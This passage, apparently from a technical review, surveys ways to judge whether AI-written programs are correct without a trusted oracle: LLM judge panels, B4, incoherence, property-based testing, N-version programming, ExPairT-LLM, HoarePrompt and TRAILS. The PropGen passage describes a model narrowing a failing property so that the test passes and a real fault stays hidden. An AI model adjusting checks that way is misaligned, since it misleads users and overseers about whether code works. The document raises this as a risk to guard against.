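A different model might avoid some of the first judge's mistakes, but it can still share others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the same formula the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

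The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to better judges, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The panel judged language questions rather than program outputs, so the exact figures may not apply to code.

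This evidence favours one strong second judge over a panel of weaker ones. The user could save money by consulting the second judge only about outputs the first judge flagged. That would prevent some false rejects, but it would not catch wrong outputs that the first judge approved.

### Lessons from selecting among many programs

A related problem arises when a model has written many programs and many tests, and any of them may be wrong. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five tests and four programs for adding two numbers. Two correct programs pass tests 1, 2 and 3. A wrong program passes tests 2 to 5, but tests 4 and 5 expect wrong answers, so choosing the program that passes the most tests would select the wrong one.

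Their method, B4, groups programs that pass the same tests. For each group, it assumes those programs are correct and calculates how well this explains all the results, given some prior assumptions. In the example, the correct pair scores about ten times as high as the wrong program. One assumption is that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. This can fail if the model misreads the task, because its programs and tests may then contain the same mistake.

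*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) replaced B4's approximation with an exact calculation of each program's probability of being correct under the same model. The exact calculation selected the same programs as B4 with its default settings in all 2,421 comparisons. This suggests that any improvement in these cases would have to come from better evidence or better prior assumptions rather than more exact calculation.

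*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how much each test counts. A test gets more weight if the programs that pass it also do well on the other tests. A test that every program passes gets no weight, because it doesn't help separate good programs from bad ones. On HumanEval, this method selected a correct program for 84.15% of tasks, compared with 80.49% when all tests counted equally.

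Sun and colleagues used about 200 programs per task, so a user with one candidate can't calculate these weights. The principle still applies to `rounded_avg`, where eight inputs that almost any version would handle correctly should not outweigh a well-supported flag on (7, 5).

### Leaving some programs undecided

The user doesn't have to accept or reject every program automatically. A rule in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) accepts a program only if its uncertainty score is below a cut-off chosen on other tasks. With a judge, the user could accept programs without flags, reject those with several well-supported flags, and review the rest.

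This can be quick if the judge quotes the rule that each flag is based on. For the input (7, 5), the user would see the output `'0b0'` beside the sentence that requires -1, and could reject the program at once, whatever its score.

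## Comparing runs with each other instead of with the specification

A judge has to work out from the specification whether each output is right. A tester can avoid some of that work by comparing outputs with one another, either from one program on related inputs or from several programs on the same input. A short script can do the comparison, but the tester still has to know how the outputs should be related.

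### Relations between runs of one program

Some checks on a single program use metamorphic relations, such as sin(π − x) = sin(x).

Inverse functions give another check. If one program compresses a file and another decompresses it, running both should return the original file. This check detects any difference from the original, but two programs that return their input unchanged would also pass. It doesn't work for `rounded_avg`, which has no inverse because (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all return `'0b11'`.

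The correct `rounded_avg` program violates a plausible metamorphic relation, that adding 1 to both arguments should raise the result by 1. The relation holds from (1, 5) to (2, 6), where the result rises from 3 to 4. But the program returns 2 for both (1, 2) and (2, 3), because Python rounds both 1.5 and 2.5 to the even number 2. From (2, 3) to (3, 4), the result rises by 2.

The relation fails for every pair with n below m whose average ends in one half. Of the 5,050 pairs from 1 to 100 with n at most m, 2,500 fail, so a tester who tried nine random pairs would almost certainly reject the correct program. The relation holds for the exact average, but it holds for the rounded average only if halves always round the same way. Adding 2 to both arguments avoids the problem, because the result then rises by 2 whether halves round up, down or to the nearest even number.

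The corrected relation still doesn't expose the missing check. It applies only when n is at most m, where the faulty program is right. When n is greater than m, the result should stay the same, and the faulty program passes because it returns `'0b0'` for both (7, 5) and (9, 7). A program that is wrong in the same way on both inputs can satisfy a relation between them. A better relation is that all pairs with n greater than m should give the same result. The faulty program violates it by returning `'0b0'` for (7, 5) and crashing on (6, 5), but it would pass if the tester chose (7, 5) and (8, 5).

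### How often model-written properties are right

Models can propose such relations, along with simpler properties such as "the result is never negative". In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 do this for 100 Python packages. The model read the code and documentation, proposed properties and wrote tests that checked each one on many generated inputs. When a test failed, the model decided whether the property or the program was wrong, then revised the test or wrote a bug report.

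It wrote 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 from the 80% that the model scored highest, and judged 56% of them to be real bugs. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a later, stricter scale, 18 were real bugs. Even people found these decisions hard, and the two reviewers agreed only modestly before discussing their answers.

One real bug was in a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should give back the original dictionary, but the function kept returning the first chunk. A false alarm came from a function that calculates the date of Easter. The model's test required the date to be a Sunday, but it sometimes wasn't when the function used the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendars differ. Another test required a class called `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, but its maintainers had never meant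 it to.

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same tool with Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three and had not yet answered the other 68. This is a much better record than in 2025, but the model had already screened the reports, so the figures don't show how often its first attempt at a property was wrong.

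That review seems to matter a lot. Naziri and colleagues also describe Proptest-AI, an earlier tool that writes properties from documentation but never runs the tests. In its best configuration, which used GPT-4, only 42% of its tests ran without errors and passed.

About 41% of the newer tests compared an output with another run or another implementation, and the rest checked a stated condition. The documentation stated the property behind 78% of them, which is encouraging for a user who has a specification but no trusted code.

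Revising a property is risky when nobody knows whether the program is correct. *PropGen* (2026) describes a tool that writes properties for mobile apps and repairs those that raise false alarms. The tool repaired 118 of 127, mostly by changing when the property applied or what result it required. Such a repair could hide the fault in `rounded_avg`. Suppose a model proposes that every result other than -1 must lie between n and m, and the program returns `'0b0'` for (7, 5). If the model then limits the property to pairs where n ≤ m, the test passes and the fault remains. The model should change a property only when the specification justifies the change.

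### Comparing several programs

Several programs for the same task should all return the same output for the same input. Language models have made such programs easy to obtain.

Early methods used them to select the best program from a large pool. MBR-Exec (2022), described earlier, chooses the program whose outputs agree most with the others'. CodeT (2023) adds model-written tests with expected outputs. It groups the programs that pass the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. In the B4 example from the previous section, the group of two correct programs passes three tests and scores 6, while the wrong program, in a group by itself, passes four tests and scores 4. Both methods select a program even when every program in the pool is wrong.

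Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use disagreement to estimate how often the model is wrong on a task. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs that the model writes independently for the same specification, and let X be a random typical input. The incoherence is

I = P( Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X) ).

Anyone can estimate I by running the programs. Let E be the error defined in the first section, averaged over all the programs the model might write. The inequality I ≤ 2E links the two, and it has a short proof:

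1. If both programs return the correct output, f*(X), they agree. So if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
2. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most the probability that Π₁ is wrong or Π₂ is wrong. That is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities.
3. Both programs come from the same model and specification, so each is wrong with probability E, and the sum is 2E.

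The error is therefore at least half the incoherence. If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's programs are wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. The inequality sets no upper limit on the error.

A tester who only wants to know whether the programs ever disagree can draw two new programs and a new input, compare the outputs, and repeat. If the incoherence is at least ε, the probability that N comparisons all show agreement is at most (1 − ε)^N. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

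N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

comparisons, rounded up. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that makes 299. Measuring the incoherence itself to within one percentage point, with the same confidence, would take 18,445.

If each comparison used two new programs, 299 comparisons would require 598 programs. Valentin and colleagues save money by having the model write only ten programs and comparing random pairs of them on 1,000 inputs. The result applies to those ten programs and only approximates what the model might write on other attempts.

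### How many errors incoherence detects

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP. They made the inputs by mutating the benchmarks' own test inputs, which a user with only a specification wouldn't have. They counted a task as having an error if any tested output differed from the reference solution's, and counted the error as detected if the generated programs also disagreed with each other on some input.

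On average, incoherence detected 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. Complete agreement among ten programs is some evidence of correctness but does not guarantee it. When the programs never disagreed, their outputs were wrong 18.7% of the time on MBPP, compared with 30.1% across all tasks, and 4.7% of the time on HumanEval, compared with 10.5%.

Incoherence is more useful for comparing models than for judging individual tasks. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed no disagreement, and again by how many showed no error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean the same order. Across a single model's tasks, the correlation between incoherence and error was lower, averaging 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval.

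More programs detect more errors. The table shows the share of tasks with errors that incoherence detected for GPT-4o.

| Programs per task | MBPP (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 33 |
| 10 | 72 | 70 |
| 50 | 81 | 82 |

Using 50 programs instead of ten raised the cost for MBPP from about $9 to $44. Using more inputs helped less. With ten programs, going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised detection from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's answers more varied, added almost no cost. Going from 0.2 to 1.0 raised detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval.

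The averages combine very different results from individual models. On HumanEval, incoherence detected 92% of the tasks with errors for the small Llama 3.1 8B, but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When Opus's ten programs never disagreed, their average error was 6.0%, hardly lower than its overall average of 6.3%. Opus made fewer mistakes than the small model, but it tended to repeat them in all ten programs. If newer models are even more consistent, comparing several programs from one model may reveal few of its errors.

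### When correct programs disagree

Valentin and colleagues say that incoherence never gives a false positive, because programs without errors cannot disagree. This follows from their proof, which assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. The earlier example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 violates this assumption, because one correct program can return 4 and 6 while another returns 3 and 7. The inequality still holds if f* always returns 4 and 6, but then returning 3 and 7 counts as an error.

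The same thing happens with `rounded_avg` when the specification doesn't say how to round halves. Suppose half of a model's programs round halves up and the rest round them to the nearest even number. These conventions give different results on 12.5% of the pairs from 1 to 100. Two randomly chosen programs follow different conventions half the time, so the incoherence is 6.25%, even though every program is defensible under the specification.

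The experiment couldn't have revealed this problem, because it counted every difference from the reference solution as an error. Mutation can also produce inputs that the specification doesn't allow, such as (0, 5). One good program might reject this input while another returns 2, and neither contradicts the specification.

A user checking one candidate program can get another kind of false alarm, because a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. If the candidate is correct but one of nine other programs is faulty, the incoherence is above zero, and the user would be wrong to reject the candidate for that reason. The user should look at the input on which the programs disagree before deciding.

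### When wrong programs agree

Suppose a model writes ten versions of `rounded_avg`, and three leave out the opening check. On (7, 5), those three return `'0b0'` and the other seven return -1. If a tester draws two programs at random with replacement, as in Valentin and colleagues' method, the two programs disagree on this input with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The table shows what happens as more programs make the same mistake.

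| Programs without the check | Error on (7, 5) | Incoherence on (7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.42 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

Incoherence measures how much programs disagree with each other. If ten programs run on the same input and all the wrong ones return the same output, incoherence is the same whether three or seven are wrong, and it is zero whether all ten are wrong or none are. Choosing the most common output gives the correct result when three are wrong, but not when seven are.

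How often this happens depends on whether programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers working on safety-critical software had argued that they could test two versions of a program against each other without checking whether the outputs were correct, because separate teams were unlikely to make identical mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

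In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

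Some students made the same mistakes. For example, more than one program checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees, which also gives a straight line.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

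The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many of these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle is larger than necessary if the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

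Even so, taking the majority output of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs and caused more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), came to a similar conclusion after testing twelve models on 224 contest problems in five languages. It left out six problems that allow several correct outputs. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with a majority vote among three and 0.91 among five. These gains were only 43% (three programs) and 44% (five) of what independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%.

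Using different models helped most, using different programming languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped at all. Even the most reliable pair of models, at 0.97, did no better than its stronger model alone, at 0.98.

Shared failures were more common on edge cases, where a tester most needs help. An average of 72% of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on edge cases, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs.

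These figures somewhat overstate the problem for a tester who compares outputs, because two programs can fail on the same input and still return different wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues also found programs with the same misunderstanding that failed on different inputs. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs looked at the size of a grid instead of its layout, but the 34 had 16 different patterns of failure, so comparing their outputs would reveal many of the faults.

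Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested whether it is better to pair an LLM-written program with a human-written one than with another LLM-written one. They paired programs from 14 models with submissions to a contest website written before LLMs were in common use. For two of the study's three problems, the table shows how many times less often two programs failed together than a single program failed.

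| Kind of pair | 3n+1, average failure rate 1 in 10,000 | Factovisors, average failure rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two LLM programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One human and one LLM program | 6,342 | 407 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems, though on Factovisors they were still far from independent. The researchers warn that estimates at such low failure rates can depend on a single remaining fault.

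Results on the 3n+1 problem also suggest that the fault in `rounded_avg` is common. The problem gives two integers, i and j, and asks for the longest sequence that an arithmetic rule produces from any starting number between them. Almeida and colleagues used 5,000 inputs, with i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50. On 3,725 of them, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 of the possible pairs have i greater than j, so many people probably assumed the smaller number would come first. Two programs drawn from the human programs would both fail on such an input about 18% of the time.

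The smaller open models also did badly on 3,725 of the inputs, so combining their programs with human ones would leave many of these failures undetected. A tester should therefore get the comparison programs from a different model than the one that wrote the candidate, preferably a stronger one.

### Judging only the inputs on which programs differ

Testers can also use disagreements to choose which inputs are most worth judging. LLMCodeChoice (2024) looks for such inputs by fuzzing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, and by symbolic execution, which works out from the code which values would lead to different results. It then relies on a model to identify the correct output. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2026), in *ExPairT-LLM*, point out that the method assumes the model is always right, and that the search often fails when inputs must follow complicated rules.

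Their own method, ExPairT-LLM, asks a model two kinds of question. One shows it the outputs from two groups of programs and asks which fit the task better. The other shows it two programs and asks whether they always behave alike and, if not, for an input on which they differ. The method works as follows:

1. Run all the programs on a few inputs and group those that return the same outputs.
2. Ask the model to compare every pair of groups, and keep the group that wins the most comparisons.
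3. Ask whether the first program in that group is equivalent to each of the others. If the model gives an input on which two programs differ, run both to confirm it.
4. If they do differ, split the group using the new input and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the first program.

This example uses four versions of `rounded_avg`. Program A is correct, B lacks the opening check, C rounds halves up, and D always returns n in binary. The first inputs are (1, 5) and (7, 13).

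| Input | Outputs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) and (7, 13) | A, B and C: `'0b11'`, `'0b1010'`; D: `'0b1'`, `'0b111'` | A, B and C |
| (7, 5) | A and C: `-1`; B: `'0b0'` | A and C |
| (2, 3) | A: `'0b10'`; C: `'0b11'` | The specification doesn't say |

The model has to find the inputs (7, 5) and (2, 3) itself. If it wrongly labels A and B as equivalent, it may never test the missing check. In the last row, the method has to choose between A and C, although only the user can decide how to round halves.

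Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the method returns a correct program if the pool contains one and the model answers every question correctly, but the model they used, o1-mini, made mistakes. When one of two groups was correct, it chose that group 87% of the time for programs written by CodeLlama and 96% for those by DeepSeek-Coder. When it compared a correct program with a wrong one, its success rate at finding an input on which they differed was 72% for CodeLlama and 61% for DeepSeek-Coder.

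The tournament can correct some mistakes, because a correct group can lose one comparison and still win the most overall. But when only two groups remain, as in every row of the table above, one wrong answer eliminates the correct program. The researchers also assume that the model's mistakes are independent because they ask it each question separately. But a model that misreads a rule will often misread it again in a new conversation, as the previous section explained.

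The researchers tested 25 programs per task. The table shows how often each method selected a correct one, for four of the eleven combinations of benchmark and model.

| Programs | ExPairT-LLM (%) | B4 (%) | CodeT (%) | No selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 89.1 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 40.3 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 91.6 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 65.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 54.6 |
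| APPS, Codex | 81.4 | 54.3 | 50.2 | 25.8 |

Across all eleven, ExPairT-LLM beat B4 by 13.0 percentage points on average. The scores leave out tasks on which every program was correct or every program was wrong, so they don't measure how the methods perform when no program is correct. The comparison also favours ExPairT-LLM, because its judge was much stronger than the models that wrote the programs, while B4 and CodeT used tests from an earlier study.

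A second experiment removed that advantage by having the same model both write ten programs and judge them. On LiveCodeBench, o1-mini's success rate rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 71.4% to 92.9%. Models can apparently compare outputs well even on tasks where their own first program is often wrong.

Most of the benefit came from having the model judge the outputs. On HumanEval, choosing the largest group of programs instead lowered the success rate by 24.6 points, while leaving out the search for new inputs lowered it by 7.7 points. Choosing the largest group would probably work better with newer models, as it did in the Semantic Voting study. ExPairT-LLM needed about 26 questions per task on HumanEval, roughly one for each program.

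A user with a single candidate can use this idea without running a tournament. Another model writes a few programs for the same specification, the harness runs them all on the same inputs, and the judge first checks the inputs where the candidate's output differs from theirs. The faulty `rounded_avg` would differ from any correct program on (7, 5), so the comparison would direct the judge to that input however many ordinary inputs the tester had included.

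The judge should still check some outputs on which all the programs agree, including at least one from each scenario, in case every program has the same fault.

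## Measuring how often the method is right

Researchers test a judging method on programs they already know to be correct or faulty. They hide the labels, let the method accept or reject each program, and count the results. Suppose a method judges 100 correct and 100 faulty programs, and accepts 85 of the correct ones and 25 of the faulty ones. These invented counts form a *confusion matrix*:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
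|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 85 | 15 (false rejects) |
| Faulty programs | 25 (false accepts) | 75 |

The method is right about 160 of the 200 programs, so its accuracy is 80%.

### What an acceptance is worth

A user sees only that the method accepted the program. By Bayes' rule, what that is worth depends on the *base rate*, the share of candidates that are correct. If this share is p, an accepted program is correct with probability

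0.85p / (0.85p + 0.25(1 − p)).

| Correct candidates | Accepted program is correct | Accuracy | MCC | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 77% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 77% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 97% | 84% | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The method's error rates are the same in every row, but when only 20% of candidates are correct, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. Real base rates vary about this much, as Claude Haiku 4.5's results on two benchmarks showed earlier.

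Accuracy can be misleading too. If 90% of candidates are correct, accepting every program without looking gives 90% accuracy, which beats this method's 84%. Most studies of the problem therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct programs accepted, TN the faulty programs rejected, FP the false accepts and FN the false rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

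For the confusion matrix above, the MCC is (85 × 75 − 25 × 15) / √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90), or about 0.60. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If the two groups are the same size and the method is equally accurate on both, the MCC is twice the accuracy minus 1. An MCC of 0.25 then means the method is right 62.5% of the time.

P4 combines four shares: how many accepted programs are correct, how many correct programs the method accepts, how many rejected programs are faulty, and how many faulty programs it rejects. It is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low:

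P4 = 4 × TP × TN / (4 × TP × TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)).

It ranges from 0 to 1, and a coin flip scores 0.5 when the groups are equal in size. Both scores change with the base rate, so they are hard to compare across datasets. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the acceptance rate for correct programs and the rejection rate for faulty ones, avoids this problem. It is 80% in every row of the table.

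### HoarePrompt: following a program without running it

TRAILS's main competitor, *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reads the code without running it. It adapts Hoare logic, which describes a piece of code by what is true before it runs (the precondition) and afterwards (the postcondition). A model writes these descriptions in ordinary English.

In HoarePrompt, the model first works out from the specification which inputs are allowed. It then goes through the program piece by piece and describes the possible values of the variables at each point. It handles loops by unrolling, which means describing three passes in turn, then using them as examples to describe the whole loop. HoarePrompt adds the most important descriptions to the code as comments, and the model decides whether the commented program meets the specification.

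For the faulty `rounded_avg`, a good description after the loop would be "`total` is the sum of the integers from n through m, or 0 if n is greater than m". The last part points to the missing check, even though nobody has run the program on (7, 5).

In one example, a program meant to find the largest product of any sublist had a wrongly indented line, so it updated the best result only once, after the loop had ended. Four models identified the bug in 0% to 50% of their responses without the descriptions and in 12% to 100% with them.

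For a larger test, Bouras and colleagues built CoCoClaNeL, a set of 645 programs that people submitted to Codeforces contests in the first half of 2024. Of these, 322 are wrong. They chose wrong submissions that came just before a correct one, because these were likely to contain subtle mistakes. The table shows the MCC of four methods.

| Model | Step-by-step reading | Model-written tests | HoarePrompt without unrolling | Full HoarePrompt |
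|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.231 | 0.259 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.157 | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.250 |

In step-by-step reading, the model receives the specification and the code, reasons about them and gives a verdict. HoarePrompt improves on this by 61% on average, raising MCC from 0.14 to 0.22, which is still low. With Llama-3.1-70B, HoarePrompt accepted 90% of the correct programs but also 69% of the faulty ones.

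The tests with model-written expected outputs failed for a different reason. They accepted only 5% to 11% of the correct programs, because each program was run on 13 to 28 tests on average and was rejected if it failed any of them.

With Qwen2.5-72B, full HoarePrompt used about 304,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per program, compared with 36,000 without unrolling and 5,000 for step-by-step reading.

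### How accurate TRAILS was

Tambon and Papadakis tested TRAILS on 161 tasks from CoCoClaNeL and 119 from LiveCodeBench. A small, older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench task. For each task in either set, the researchers used one correct and one faulty program where they had both. That gave about 70 correct and 70 faulty programs for LiveCodeBench, and about 150 of each for CoCoClaNeL.

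The judges were the three open models described earlier, which have 24 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each method three times and averaged the scores. The table shows the MCC at TRAILS's preferred threshold of 0.8.

| Dataset | Model | TRAILS | HoarePrompt without unrolling | Step-by-step reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 0.661 | 0.605 | 0.612 |
| LiveCodeBench | Devstral-Small | 0.508 | 0.357 | 0.463 |
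| LiveCodeBench | Olmo-3.1 | 0.606 | 0.355 | 0.464 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Qwen3-Coder | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.186 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Devstral-Small | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.212 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Olmo-3.1 | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

TRAILS had the best score in every row. But the paper's headline result, a 39% improvement in MCC, is a rise from 0.186 to 0.259 for Qwen3-Coder on CoCoClaNeL. For a method equally accurate on correct and faulty programs, that would mean being right 63% of the time instead of 59%. The 39% comes from using a threshold of 0.7, and the improvement is 32% at the preferred threshold of 0.8.

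Choosing the threshold on these same programs makes the scores look somewhat better than they would on new ones. This doesn't explain the whole advantage, because TRAILS also beat both competitors in all six rows with a threshold of 0.7. At 0.6, TRAILS did worse than step-by-step reading for Olmo-3.1 on CoCoClaNeL, with an MCC of 0.317.

The comparison with HoarePrompt is less convincing on CoCoClaNeL. With about 300 programs, an MCC near 0.25 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so TRAILS's leads of 0.02 with Qwen3-Coder and 0.04 with Devstral-Small could be due to chance. The comparison also used the version of HoarePrompt without unrolling, which takes less computation. In the earlier experiment, unrolling raised HoarePrompt's average MCC from 0.18 to 0.22.

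### Which programs each method got right

Tambon and Papadakis also counted the programs that each method judged correctly in all three runs. The table adds up their counts for the three models, so one program can count up to three times.

| Dataset and method | Correct, always accepted | Faulty, always rejected | Correct, only this method | Faulty, only this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, TRAILS | 150 | 154 | 34 | 36 |
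| LiveCodeBench, HoarePrompt | 152 | 117 | 9 | 7 |
| LiveCodeBench, step-by-step reading | 144 | 142 | 4 | 12 |
| CoCoClaNeL, TRAILS | 248 | 204 | 130 | 44 |
| CoCoClaNeL, HoarePrompt | 177 | 233 | 36 | 15 |
| CoCoClaNeL, step-by-step reading | 118 | 331 | 11 | 72 |

On LiveCodeBench, TRAILS was the only reliable method for 70 cases, many more than either competitor. On CoCoClaNeL, it mainly avoided false rejects. It always accepted more than twice as many correct programs as step-by-step reading, but always rejected far fewer faulty ones. The combined totals are nearly equal, at 452 programs for TRAILS and 449 for step-by-step reading.

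If half the programs were correct, the published MCC and P4 scores give a rough estimate of the error rates. For Qwen3-Coder on CoCoClaNeL, they imply that TRAILS accepted about 70% of the correct programs and 46% of the faulty ones, while step-by-step reading accepted about 30% and 15%. An accepted program would be correct about 60% of the time with TRAILS and 67% with step-by-step reading. A user who mainly wants to avoid faulty programs might therefore prefer step-by-step reading, despite its lower MCC.

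The estimate for LiveCodeBench is much better, with TRAILS accepting about 91% of the correct programs and 25% of the faulty ones.

The researchers also measured stability across three runs. Of the programs that TRAILS rejected at least once, 74% to 98% were faulty and rejected all three times, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 56% to 85% for step-by-step reading. Acceptances were much less reliable. Of the programs that TRAILS accepted at least once, only 31% to 60% were correct and accepted all three times, about the same as for step-by-step reading.

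Since the methods succeed on different programs, Tambon and Papadakis suggest combining them. A cautious user could accept a program only if both TRAILS and step-by-step reading accept it. The user would then accept fewer incorrect programs but also reject more of the correct ones.

### What TRAILS costs

TRAILS used 19,000 to 22,000 tokens per task on LiveCodeBench and 27,000 to 38,000 on CoCoClaNeL. HoarePrompt without unrolling used 11,000 to 21,000 across both, and step-by-step reading used 1,100 to 2,500.

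Judging the outputs cost the most on average, but when a program crashed, repairing its inputs could account for half the total cost. On LiveCodeBench, faulty programs therefore cost significantly more to check than correct ones. On CoCoClaNeL, inputs needed repair for both correct and faulty programs because of the input mistakes described earlier.

One TRAILS check costs as much as 12 to 22 runs of step-by-step reading. Tambon and Papadakis did not test whether a majority vote over that many runs would do as well as TRAILS.

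### Judges that only read code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of models that judge code without running it. Each of 26 models was given pairs of answers to LiveCodeBench problems, one correct and one faulty, and asked which was correct. The answers were programs in one task and tests in another. Each test had an input and an expected output, and the model had only the problem description to judge it by. Judging tests this way is close to what a TRAILS judge does.

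| Judge | Choosing the correct program (%) | Choosing the correct test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 75.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 53.2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Models that reasoned at length before answering did much better than those that didn't. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

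A user with only one candidate program can't compare two. When ten of the models scored each program separately on a scale of one to five, they gave both programs in a pair the same score 37% to 60% of the time.

These are the latest CodeJudgeBench scores, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a related experiment. For each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, a judge compared four programs in pairs and chose one. Choosing at random gave a correct program for 76.0% of the problems, and a perfect judge would have reached 87.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 86.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.5%. Strong models can therefore make this kind of choice almost perfectly, at least for contest programs.

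Judging a single program is harder, and the wording of the instructions can change how often each kind of error occurs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a fix. In that study, the model gave its verdict before the explanation. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of chip-design code, got its largest improvement by asking for the reasoning before the verdict, as TRAILS does.

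Adding examples to a model's instructions can also change how often it accepts faulty programs and rejects correct ones. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), a small Gemma model accepted 78% of faulty programs. With two examples added, it accepted only 15%, but it also rejected more correct programs.

### Frontier models and real projects

Older models were already poor judges of code written for real projects. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the incorrect Java and Python functions it judged.

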